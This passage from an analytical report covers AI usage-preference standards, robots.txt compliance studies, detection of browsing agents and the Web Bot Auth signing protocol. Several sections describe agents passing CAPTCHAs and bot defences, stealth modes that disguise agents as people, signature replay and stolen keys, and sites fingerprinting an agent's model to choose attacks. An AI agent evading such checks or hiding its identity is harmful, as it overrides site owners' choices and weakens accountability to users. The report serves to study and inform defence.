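Version 08, the latest as of the end of November 2026, fills the gap with a category called AI Use. Keller and Thomson define it as giving a generative AI model any file or data, such as a web page, that is "not directly provided by the user". A site could now write `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. These labels differ from Cloudflare's, so software written only for AIPREF would find no preference in a Content-Signal line.

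The effect on agents depends on the phrase about the user. Read literally, the definition gives these results:

| What happens | Is it AI Use? |
|---|---|
| A user copies an article's text into a chatbot | No, because the user provides the text |
| A user gives a chatbot the article's web address | Undecided; the draft lists it as an open issue |
| A user asks a question, and the chatbot finds the article | Yes |
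| A browsing agent opens an airline's booking page during a task | Yes, if the agent found the page itself |

Under the last row, an airline that sets `ai-use=n` to keep its fares out of chatbot answers may not expect that it is also stating a refusal of agents that would have bought tickets. If it allows AI Use, it allows both the answers and the agents. The vocabulary has no category for acting on a site, such as filling in a form or paying. It also doesn't govern whether an agent may fetch the page. In April 2026, the group decided to leave access to robots.txt and technical controls, and to deal only with what happens to the content afterwards.

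The draft includes a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus, and the group missed its August 2026 target for completing the vocabulary.

### Which AI visitors obey robots.txt

All these signals depend on the visitor's cooperation, and the best evidence on that comes from robots.txt. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues at Duke University collected about 40 days of logs from 36 websites the university manages. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each and compared how bots behaved. On the others, they left the file unchanged and recorded which bots read it. They studied 130 bots that identified themselves.

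Compliance fell as robots.txt rules became stricter. Bots that collect data for search-engine marketing complied most often, and search engine crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and crawlers that gather AI training data fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt, so any compliance on their part was probably coincidental.

An earlier study, which Kim and colleagues cite, looks more favourable to AI companies. Six of the seven AI bots it observed had promised to respect robots.txt, and they did. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, had made no promise and did not respect it. The two results are compatible, since the earlier study mostly tested whether well-known companies keep an explicit promise, while the Duke study included many more bots. Neither result shows what an operator will do after withdrawing its promise, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT-User in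 December 2025.

Compliance is also hard to measure. Some of the violations at Duke came from impostors using a reputable bot's name. The comparison also leaves out bots without a recognisable name, and only 405 of the 19,250 user-agent strings in the logs belonged to known bots. A browsing agent that looks like Chrome would be among the rest, so the study cannot show whether such agents obey robots.txt.

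Requests on behalf of users were already common in the logs. ChatGPT-User made 3,029 visits to the Duke sites, compared with 1,225 by GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. A newspaper with similar traffic that blocked only GPTBot would still have received most of OpenAI's visits.

### The dispute over pages that a user asks for

Some operators, including Google, ignore robots.txt when their agents visit a page for a user, on the grounds that the user started the request. A browser does not check the file when a person opens an article, and a chatbot that opens the article for that person is arguably just replacing the browser.

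On this view, a refusal restricts a reader's choice of tool. That matters most to people who depend on software to read a page to them or describe its images. Version 05 of the AIPREF vocabulary listed accessibility among the reasons that could justify ignoring a preference. In a draft on end users' interests submitted to the IETF in November 2025, participants warned that blanket prohibitions could have a "chilling effect" if they ignored the benefit to users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has also criticised the IETF's work.

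Publishers reply that a user may ask the question, but the operator decides which pages to fetch and what to show. At the IETF's April meeting, participants who wanted a category for AI answers argued that this kind of fetching was replacing search traffic and reducing the number of readers sent to small publishers. They also complained about answers that damaged a publisher's reputation, such as "Frankenstein recipes" and incorrect travel itineraries. Another participant worried that users could get around a site's robots.txt by pasting a web address into a chatbot. In October 2026, Nate Hake started a thread on the IETF list titled "Why are we protecting non-consensual AI 'user' usage?"

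Some of the publishers' proposals make exceptions for users. Silver (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, argues that AI answers tend to replace the original and reduce its revenue, and proposes a category that would let sites refuse such use. But it exempts summaries that end users make directly from a lawfully acquired copy, though not those made by a search application or bot. Both sides can therefore accept that a reader may run an article through an AI tool, but they disagree about whether the reader is still the one acting when a company's server fetches the article.

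Comparing an agent to a browser is convincing when the user names a page and the agent shows it to them, but much less so when the user asks a general question and the operator's software chooses twenty pages that the user never sees. The operator is then doing much of what a search engine does, and search engines have followed robots.txt for decades. A site often cannot tell the two cases apart, because ChatGPT-User may make the request in either. A rule that treated them differently would depend on operators to report truthfully which pages their users had asked for.

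### Whether a signal binds anyone in law

A preference has legal force only where a law or contract gives it some. Version 05 of the vocabulary stated that preferences "do not themselves create rights or prohibitions", and under version 08 the recipient may choose whether to follow them. In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, digitalmedusa, who took part in the group, recalls that members knew from the beginning that enforcement would be up to the courts.

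EU copyright law is the clearest example of a law that gives such signals force. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that generates information. This permission doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right, for example by machine-readable means for online content. A company that copies the work after a valid reservation needs the rights holder's consent or another exception. The comment text that Cloudflare supplies with Content Signals invokes this article.

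The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. The Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* links the IETF's work to a measure in the code's copyright chapter and notes that the EU is pressing AI companies hard to sign up. If AIPREF finishes its vocabulary, a line such as `train-ai=n` could therefore have more force in Europe than the vocabulary itself gives it.

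The opt-out fits training better than it fits agents. Training involves copying material on a large scale to analyse it. It is less clear whether opening one page to answer one question counts as text and data mining. An agent that books a flight mainly needs fares and departure times, which copyright does not protect because they are facts. Outside the EU, the law varies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites legal research for the claim that ignoring robots.txt may have legal as well as ethical consequences.

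An agent could follow every signal on a site and still break the site's terms of use. At the April meeting, one participant proposed stating that the terms prevail over any conflicting preference. Others objected that terms posted on a site differ from a negotiated contract, and that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal documents. Version 08 says only that contracts might override preferences.

### What a user can learn about a refusal

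Anyone can read a site's robots.txt by adding `/robots.txt` to its web address, but a user would first have to know that the agent had encountered a refusal. The operator's software reads the file and decides what to do, and version 08 doesn't require it to tell the user. The user may therefore not learn that the site objected, whether the agent ignores the refusal or obeys it and leaves the source out of its answer without explanation.

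The user would also learn little about a site's terms from Content Signals or AIPREF, which let the site answer yes or no but not give a reason, a contact address or an alternative such as logging in with a subscription. RSL is more informative, because an agent could show its user the licence conditions and ask whether to pay.

Keller and Thomson caution that a robots.txt file shows only that a preference came from the server, not whose preference it is. If a site uses Cloudflare's managed service and has no robots.txt, Cloudflare writes one that disallows known AI crawlers. The site's owner may have ticked a box about AI training and never considered agents.

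Agent operators could fix much of this without waiting for a standard. An agent that obeys a rule against visiting a page has already read that rule, so it could list the pages it skipped, quote the rule that blocked each one, and give users links to open the pages themselves.

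## Browsing agents in ordinary browsers, and the attempts to detect them

A website can post rules for GPTBot because GPTBot identifies itself, which many browsing agents don't do. During 2025, AI companies released agents that operate a real browser, often the user's own, and their visits can look much like a person's to a website.

OpenAI's Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers, but later products ran on the user's computer. Perplexity built an agent into its own browser, Comet, and Anthropic made Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's browser. On October 21, 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) describes a "take control" button and a red stop button that appeared while the agent was working. Users could also choose whether to be logged in to their accounts.

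OpenAI set August 9, 2026, as the date Atlas would stop working. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension instead. By October, the extension could read a user's open tabs and fill in forms, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026).

Anthropic opened its own extension to all paying users in August 2026. Claude uses the user's existing logins and no longer needs approval for every action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Instead, a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Users can switch this off and approve the steps themselves.

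### How an agent reads and operates a page

A browsing agent works in a loop. Its software gives a language model a representation of the page, the model picks an action, such as clicking a button or entering a date, and the software performs it in the browser. The model then receives the changed page and picks another action, until it marks the task as finished.

Wang and colleagues classify agents by the input their model receives. Some read the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal outline of the page, which lists each field and its label. Others look at annotated screenshots, and some combine the two.

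On an airline's booking form, an agent that reads the DOM can find the return date field without scrolling to it. It may also read text that the page contains but does not display to the user. An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person would, and may miss a baggage fee further down the page. To check what an agent was shown, the user would need the page's code for the first kind of agent and saved screenshots for the second.

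With both methods, the agent's software sends clicks and text to the browser through a programming interface, so it doesn't need a physical mouse or keyboard. It often does this with Playwright, a tool for automating browsers. The page still registers a click or a completed field, but often without the small movements and pauses that a person would make first.

### IP addresses and user-agent strings stop working

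An agent in the user's own browser has the user's IP address, browser version and login cookies. Most browsing agents use Chrome or a browser with the same underlying code, so their user-agent strings look ordinary too.

Agents that run on a company's servers are easier to recognise, but not always by their IP addresses. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses belonged to data centres. The figure was 1–2% for the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, because those services send traffic through home internet connections. A classifier given only IP information identified the right kind of visitor 60% of the time.

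The team also sent six agents to nine test websites with different defences. These included robots.txt, filters on the user-agent string, CAPTCHAs, Cloudflare's free tools, and a calculation that takes visitors a lot of computing power to complete on a large scale. Two sites combined several defences. cURL, a simple page-fetching program, failed the CAPTCHAs and the calculation. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, passed all nine sites' defences when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. ChatGPT Agent solved a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the others, but got stuck at one of Cloudflare's checks. The usual defences still stop simple scrapers, but the most capable agents get through, and today's models are more capable than those in the test.

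### FP-Agent looks at behaviour instead

If an agent has the same browser as its user, a site can still observe how the visitor uses the page. To find out how much this reveals, Wang and colleagues had seven agents (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) book flights, shop and post in a forum on their test website. They ran each agent 1,000 times. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions. The researchers trained a classifier, FP-Agent, on 80% of all sessions to sort visitors into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people, and tested it on the rest.

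They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of visitors put in a class who belong there, with recall, the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 agents visit a site and a detector flags 80 visitors, 60 of whom are agents. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, so its F1 is 0.67. A perfect detector scores 1. With eight classes, the overall score is an average of their F1 scores.

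| Features FP-Agent used | F1 on tasks included in its training | F1 on a task left out of its training |
|---|---|---|
| 418 browser features | 0.82 | Not tested |
| 50 behavioural features | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser features did worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all reported the properties of the computer they ran on, so their fingerprints were identical on the same Mac. ChatGPT Agent was easier to recognise because it always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font.

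Behaviour separated the agents from people much more clearly. The agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the page. Several agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once, and those that typed averaged less than ten milliseconds between keystrokes. Some agents scrolled directly to the element they needed, which suggests they were using the DOM to read the page, while others scrolled down in steps, as an agent that relies on screenshots would.

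Collecting this evidence takes time. FP-Agent's score levelled off after about a minute with both sets of features and after about three minutes with behaviour alone, which is as long as most agents needed for the whole task. An agent that only reads a price may leave before a site can classify it this way.

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus identifies itself and Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot, which is probably how the controls recognised it. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had been trained on these seven agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls are mainly meant for crawlers, and the company sells more advanced detection to large customers.

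### Would it work on other websites?

FP-Agent's score using behavioural features fell from 0.999 to 0.63 when it was trained only on shopping and forum sessions and then tested on flight bookings. It had apparently learned, in part, how each agent performs a particular task. Adding browser features recovered most of the loss, but the experiment covered only three tasks on one purpose-built site, and real websites vary far more. FP-Agent also has no class for agents absent from its training data.

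The human sample is just as narrow, because students at one university can't represent everyone who visits an airline's website. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer, and a password manager fills in a field all at once, much as some of the agents did. A detector trained on data from few such users may misclassify them as software.

Some detectors do badly because they have only two possible answers, human or bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four of this type in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, and three classified between 30% and 39% of agents as human. Detectors with a third category for agents caught every one, even when the agents imitated human mouse movements. They recognized the agents by a trace of Playwright, the only automation tool in the test, so the result may not apply to agents that control the browser in another way. The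 human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents were filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, so the detectors may have partly learned to distinguish those activities.

Fayolle and colleagues combined network and browser traits, without behavioural data, and got an F1 of 0.993. They made all the human visits themselves on two Linux laptops, so this score is weak evidence of the error rate among the public.

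Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents they tested were trying to look human. Later agents may well try, and *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tests bot defences against software that generates mouse movements and keystrokes.

### What a small error rate means for a million visits

FP-Agent made no mistakes on its test sessions when it used both sets of features. But the test included only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human visits, or 27,000 per million, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 109 independent sessions, so the perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate that high. The real uncertainty is greater because each student contributed several sessions, which means the sessions weren't fully independent.

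Even a much better detector can make many mistakes if most visitors are people. Suppose a shop receives a million human visits and 10,000 agent visits in a month, and its detector finds 99% of the agents:

| Human visits wrongly flagged | Number of human visits flagged | Number of agent visits flagged | Share of flagged visits that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
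| 0.01% | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

In the first row, the shop's detector is 99% accurate, yet half of the visits it flags are from people. If agent visits also rose to a million, only 1% of flagged visits would be human, but the shop would still flag 10,000 human visits a month.

These errors would probably affect some people more than others. If a detector mistakes someone's way of typing or moving the mouse for automation, it may do so on every visit and on every site that uses the same product.

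The harm this does depends on how the site responds. If the site blocks the visitor, a person may be unable to buy and the shop may lose a sale. A puzzle is less drastic, but some agents can now solve it, so it may mainly delay people.

### Why detection and imitation drive each other on

Blocking agents gives their operators a reason to make them resemble people. As the agents change, older signs of automation become less useful, and detection companies look for subtler ones or retrain their classifiers on new traffic. Operators then have a reason to change their agents again. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during a four-month study.

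Detectors still have an advantage over crude disguises. Several agents offer a "stealth" mode, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made the agents easier to detect, because the altered traits contradicted one another. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which AI model was controlling an agent from its clicks, scrolling and timing. A simple disguise made their classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on disguised sessions restored most of the lost accuracy.

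Constantly retraining a detector requires a steady supply of recent traffic, which Cloudflare has but a small airline or local newspaper doesn't. The faster agents change, the more these smaller sites will depend on a few detection companies to decide which visitors are human.

### What detection costs human visitors

A site that cannot reliably recognise agents can make everyone prove they are human. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks visitors' browsers and gives some of them a further test, runs nearly three billion times a day. Fayolle and colleagues found that combining defences stopped most automated tools, but they warn that several CAPTCHAs in a row may make a site much harder for people to use.

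A site can also require visitors to log in, which gives it an account to limit or suspend. People can then no longer read the site or compare prices anonymously. The requirement does little against an agent in the user's own browser, because the agent can use the user's login.

Newer detection products require less of visitors but monitor them more closely. Cloudflare's Precursor, which Elmore and Wolters describe in *Introducing Precursor*, adds a script to a site's pages and tracks a visitor throughout the session. The script records pointer movements, typing rhythm, and whether the page is visible. Cloudflare's servers then check whether these signals are consistent, for example whether typing happens only when a text field is active. Reloading the page does not clear the record. A site can run Precursor in the background or challenge any visitor whose session it has not yet verified.

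Elmore and Wolters argue that this will interrupt people less, because a whole session provides better evidence than a single test. That is plausible, but they publish no error rates. Precursor also has to observe human visitors to find the agents. Elmore and Wolters say that it records when someone presses a key but not which key, and that Cloudflare does not link the data to accounts or lasting profiles, but visitors have to trust Cloudflare on this.

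Similar scripts can put people who use agents at risk by identifying the model behind an agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon tasks, and F1 scores for identifying individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, far above chance. The operator of a malicious site who identifies an agent's model can choose an attack that has worked on that model before. The user may not know that this has happened, or even which model the agent uses.

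### Why blocking every agent rewards the ones that hide

Websites have good reason to look for automation, since criminals use it to try stolen passwords and ticket touts use it to buy seats before anyone else can. But detecting automation doesn't reveal whether a customer sent the software to buy one ticket or a tout sent it to buy hundreds. Pattison and colleagues object that many platforms treat both uses as malicious bots.

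Suppose two companies offer equally good agents, but one identifies its agent to every website and the other makes its agent look like an ordinary browser. If an airline blocks every agent it recognises, only the second company's customers can use their agent to book flights there. The first company's customers then have a reason to switch, even if they don't know why their agent fails. The airline sees fewer agents in its logs and may conclude that its policy is working.

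The Cloudflare test showed the same problem on a small scale, since the agent it blocked was the one on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Perplexity has refused to label Comet's traffic. A company can have other reasons for refusing, but under a general ban on agents, it loses access if it labels its traffic.

Hiding an agent also makes it harder for its user to hold anyone responsible. If the agent books the wrong date, the airline's records may look as though the customer made the mistake. The airline doesn't know it is dealing with an agent, so it can't ask the agent to confirm the date with its user, and it can't report a recurring fault to the agent's operator.

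According to Pattison and colleagues, platforms often block agents or make their access worse without saying so. An agent may then report that a flight has no seats left when the airline has refused to show it any. The user can't tell whether the flight is full, the agent made a mistake or the airline blocked the agent.

If a site detects a hidden agent, it may punish the user, who could lose an account and its contacts, while the agent's developer loses nothing on that site. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, a product executive at the social network X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access of the kind OpenClaw offers.

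A site could reverse operators' incentive to hide their agents by admitting agents that identify themselves, with limits on what they may do, and blocking those it catches hiding. But touts would then have good reason to copy a trusted agent's label, and a user-agent string would not stop them.

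## Signed requests that identify an agent's operator

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard under which automated visitors sign their requests cryptographically, so agents can identify themselves in a way that impostors cannot copy. OpenAI, Google and Amazon already sign some of their agents' requests. A signature often lets a site trace an agent to a company, but it can't show whether a user asked for what the agent did.

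### How a site checks a signature

Public-key signatures use a pair of matching keys, which are very long numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a text to produce a signature, a string of characters that is valid only for that text. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the text. If even one character has changed, the check fails. The public key can't produce signatures, so it is safe to publish.

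Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, apply this to web requests:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed location on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software selects certain parts, such as the name of the site and the path of the page, and signs them with the private key.
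3. The software adds three headers to the request: Signature, Signature-Input and Signature-Agent.
4. The site fetches the public key from the address in Signature-Agent, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
5. The site decides how to treat the request.

The operator and the site do not need to have been in contact before. The operator can also move to new servers without losing its identity, because the signature does not depend on an IP address. The agent can keep an ordinary browser's user-agent string, which some pages need to display properly.

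This is how a signed request to an airline might look, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

```
GET /flights/lisbon-oslo HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796119200;
                 expires=1796119500;
                 keyid="ba3e64==";
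                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc==:
```

| Field | What it means here |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The operator publishes its keys at agents.example |
| `sig` | A label that connects the three headers, since a request can carry several signatures |
| `"@authority"` | The signature covers the site's name, airline.example |
| `"@method"` and `"@path"` | It covers the method, GET, and the path of the page |
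| `"signature-agent"` | It covers the operator's address, so nobody can replace that address with another |
| `created` and `expires` | The signature is valid from 10:00 to 10:05 UTC on December 1, 2026, in seconds counted from the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A short code, computed from the key, that tells the site which published key to use |
| `tag` | The signature is meant for Web Bot Auth |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

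A site that checks a signature may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to tell, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat the last case separately, since an outage is not evidence of fraud.

The site also has to search its stored keys by both address and `keyid`. If it used `keyid` alone, a spammer whose public key was stored on an earlier visit could sign with the matching private key, put OpenAI's address in Signature-Agent and pass as OpenAI.

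### Replay and stolen keys

A signature protects only the parts of a request it covers, and the draft requires it to cover very few. An agent may sign just the site's name and its own key address. Anyone who obtains such a request can then reuse the signature for any other page or form on the same site until it expires, which is called replay. The signature wouldn't work on a different site, because it covers the original site's name.

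Encryption keeps outsiders from reading requests on their way to the site, but an intermediary that decrypts traffic for the site could copy a signed request. The copied signature works only until it expires, and if it covers the method and path, it works only for requests that match them. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison recorded a ChatGPT request whose signature was valid for one hour. The signature covered the site's name, the method and the path, and it included a nonce, a value meant to be used once. A site that remembers nonces can reject a second request with the same one, but the draft lets sites decide whether to do this.

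None of these parts includes the body of the request, which carries what a visitor has entered in a form. When an agent books a flight, the body contains the passenger's name and the travel date. To cover these details, the agent has to compute a short code from the body, then send and sign that code too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. If a customer later disputes the travel date, the airline has its own record of the form but may have no cryptographic evidence of which date the agent entered.

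The draft provides no way to alert sites that an operator's private key has been stolen. The operator can delete the matching public key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. The draft's sample directory can be cached for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the named address signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A ticket tout can register a domain, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures. If sites block that domain, the tout can register another.

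The site can tell that today's visitor holds a key from the same address as yesterday's, so it can judge the visitor by its record. It learns more if it already knows the domain. For example, OpenAI controls chatgpt.com, so the site can trace a request signed with a key from there to a company with a legal department. If the domain is unfamiliar, the site still has to find out who is behind it.

The draft excludes user authentication and delegation from its scope. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses another company's cloud browser. Both the agent and the browser sign the request. The website can tell that the browser passed on a request signed by the agent, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it or what Alice wanted. Other proposals would add credentials that prove a user's authority.

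Leaving users out also protects their privacy. If each person had a key, sites could recognise that person and combine their records of that person. Meunier and Major therefore suggest keys that stand for a company, a role or a product.

Signing helps accountability mainly by identifying who should answer for a harm. An airline that has kept the request headers from a disputed booking can trace the request to an operator such as OpenAI and ask it to investigate. But the signature doesn't show whether the user gave the wrong date, the agent misread the instruction or the booking page was misleading. Settling that requires the user's instruction and a record of the page the agent saw, and Web Bot Auth preserves neither.

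Even when signing works, users don't automatically benefit, because the signature goes to the website. A user who suspects that an agent placed an order would have to ask the shop, which isn't obliged to keep the headers or share them. Shops could easily fix this by including the signing address on the receipt.

### From the first drafts to a working-group draft

The idea came out of a side meeting at an IETF gathering in early 2025, according to *Web Bot Auth use Cases* (Hoyland and Hendrickson, 2025). That spring, Meunier presented two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group, one on publishing keys and one on signing requests with them. A larger meeting in Madrid that summer "showed promise", according to the IETF's *Web Bot Authentication*, but participants worried about the work's scope and whether it was achievable.

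The IETF approved a working group on October 23, 2025. Its charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search and training crawlers, web archivers, and agents that retrieve or interact with content for users. It excludes authenticating those users, assigning reputations to bots, and detecting bots that do not sign their requests. The group was to submit its technical specifications for approval by April 2026 and a document on operations by August.

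Support for the charter turned out to be weak. At the group's meeting in Montréal on November 4, several participants wanted to understand the problem before discussing a solution, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). The chairs dropped the detailed presentations, and one of them, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. In April 2026, the month the specifications were due, an IETF agenda (2026) still set aside 50 minutes of a two-hour meeting for use cases.

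The group missed the April deadline. On September 1, 2026, it adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working-group draft. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major works at Google, and both companies already use versions of the protocol.

### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser that ChatGPT uses for tasks. Akamai, Cloudflare, the bot-detection company HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel verify the signatures automatically for their customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Other sites can check the signatures themselves.

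Google began documenting its use of the protocol on May 4, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent and calls the system experimental, so its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells sites to keep checking IP addresses as well. The document also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can send the page first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the caller's later requests if the check fails.

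Amazon rents out a cloud browser, AgentCore Browser, to companies that build agents. In October 2025, Amazon added request signing to the browser so that agents would meet fewer CAPTCHAs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) lists Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN as verifiers of the signatures.

All three services run on companies' servers, where the private key can stay secret. Web Bot Auth is hardest to apply to agents that run in the user's own browser, which are also the agents that sites have the most trouble recognising. If the operator shipped its private key with a browser extension, any user could copy the key and use it to sign other software's requests. The operator could instead sign each request on its own servers, but it would then learn about every page the agent fetched.

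A valid signature doesn't guarantee admission. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced "signed agents" as a separate class that customers can use in their security rules to block these agents as easily as to admit them. Signing also makes an agent easier to block on pages with ads, where Cloudflare now blocks agents by default for new domains. Operators gain from signing only where sites offer signed agents something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs.

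### Registries, and separate keys for a platform's customers

A site can verify an agent it has never heard of, but the site's owner may not recognize the agent's address. Registries are meant to help. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format in which a registry is a plain list of web addresses, one for each agent or crawler. For example, a university could publish a list of research crawlers, and a newspaper could import it and admit every crawler on it. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) points out that people already share lists of IP addresses and robots.txt rules this way. Cloudflare publishes a registry of the bots it trusts.

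An address in the registry can lead to a card that describes the agent. The card may give a name and an email address for complaints, the robots.txt rules the agent follows, how many requests to expect, and whether the agent visits at a user's request or on the operator's schedule. An airline that keeps receiving faulty bookings could use the email address to report them. However, the operator writes the card and can leave out almost any field. An operator could also list robots.txt rules that its agent ignores, and nothing in the format would reveal this.

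It is also unclear what a registry should count as one agent. Amazon's cloud browser may serve thousands of companies, and if they all sign with Amazon's key, a shop can't tell them apart by signature. If one company uses the browser to copy the shop's whole catalogue and another uses it to buy printer paper, the shop can't block the first without also blocking the second.

According to Cloudflare, Amazon plans to solve this by giving each customer a key once the protocol matures. The draft standard likewise recommends separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants sites to tell apart. So far, the signing option in AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* is an on/off setting, with no field for a customer's own key.

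Separate keys for each customer would let a site complain to the company that built the agent, not just to the platform that company rents. Cloudflare notes that these keys do not identify individual users, which is true when the customer is a company with many users. But if the customer is one person with one agent, every site could recognise that person's agent by its key, which is the tracking that Meunier and Major warn about.

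### Would sites admit only approved bots?

The EFF welcomes the group's aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them, but in June 2026 it called the work on identifying bots "a much more dangerous path". It argues that sites could use signatures to block anyone they like, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. If sites admitted only an approved list of signed bots, they could charge for a place on it, and researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay would lose access to much of the open web. The EFF also worries about accessibility tools and research that holds governments to account.

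Sites can already try to admit only bots on an approved list, but the list is hard to enforce without also tracking IP addresses, because anyone can copy an approved bot's user-agent string. Signatures make a strict list far more practical. EFF is therefore objecting to a real effect of the technology, even though the draft standard contains no approved list and doesn't require sites to keep one.

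At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor pointed out that a site could admit a bot that identifies itself but still treat it differently. Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, might send a bot to find out what price a shop shows an anonymous visitor. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price, which makes the test worthless. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling. Gillmor added that if the people who run bots and the people who detect them keep trying to outwit each other anyway, the main result of Web Bot Auth would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

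Other participants questioned whether a bot's identity is the right thing to check. Alissa Cooper called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour and wanted the group to focus on independent operators with few resources, since commercial ones would be fine. Mark Nottingham, who presented the original motivation for the work, saw advantages in identity but acknowledged that reputations build up over time, which could concentrate the market in a few bots. Eric Rescorla wanted to limit heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. He has since co-written an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026).

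Cloudflare's market position makes these concerns more pressing. In *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, Hogg and Hwang (2025) object to the company's block on AI crawlers. They report that Cloudflare has more than 82% of the market for bot-protection software. Cloudflare keeps the list of blocked AI bots and can change it on its own. Hogg and Hwang ask what would happen if a new crawler competed with one of Cloudflare's partners. They give no example of such abuse, and at one point they treat the market share as a share of the whole web, which overstates Cloudflare's reach. But Cloudflare handles a fifth of websites, so it can still shut a new agent out of many of them with one default setting.

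Signatures could strengthen that position. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, considers the protocol sound but objects to how Cloudflare uses it. To get on Cloudflare's trusted list, an operator had to apply, meet the company's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removed bots that became inactive. These rules keep the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but they also make it hard for a new agent to qualify, since it may need to be on the list to get enough traffic.

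Supporters of the standard can reply that nobody needs permission to use the protocol. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and anyone can publish a registry, even as an email attachment. Participants also discussed the danger of gatekeepers before the group formed, and an early *DRAFT Charter* stated that the design "should not introduce any new ‘choke points’" around the identity of bots. The approved charter is milder. It commits the group only to considering the burden on bots and websites and taking care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks". It also requires the group to address the effects on the openness of the web in an operations document, which was due in August 2026. The group's page lists no draft of it.

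The present system also harms small operators. Meunier and Major point out that dedicated IP addresses are expensive and take expertise to manage, whereas a signing key costs almost nothing. A web archive could use such a key to show that a visit came from the archive. Without signatures, an impostor can overload sites under the archive's name, and those sites may block the archive.

These replies answer the charge that the protocol has a built-in gatekeeper, but not the concern about who will run the lists. At the Montréal meeting, John Levine compared the problem to spam. Anyone can run an email server and sign its messages, yet a few large mailbox companies decide which messages reach most people's inboxes. Most owners of small websites will accept whatever their security company has set instead of comparing registries of agents.

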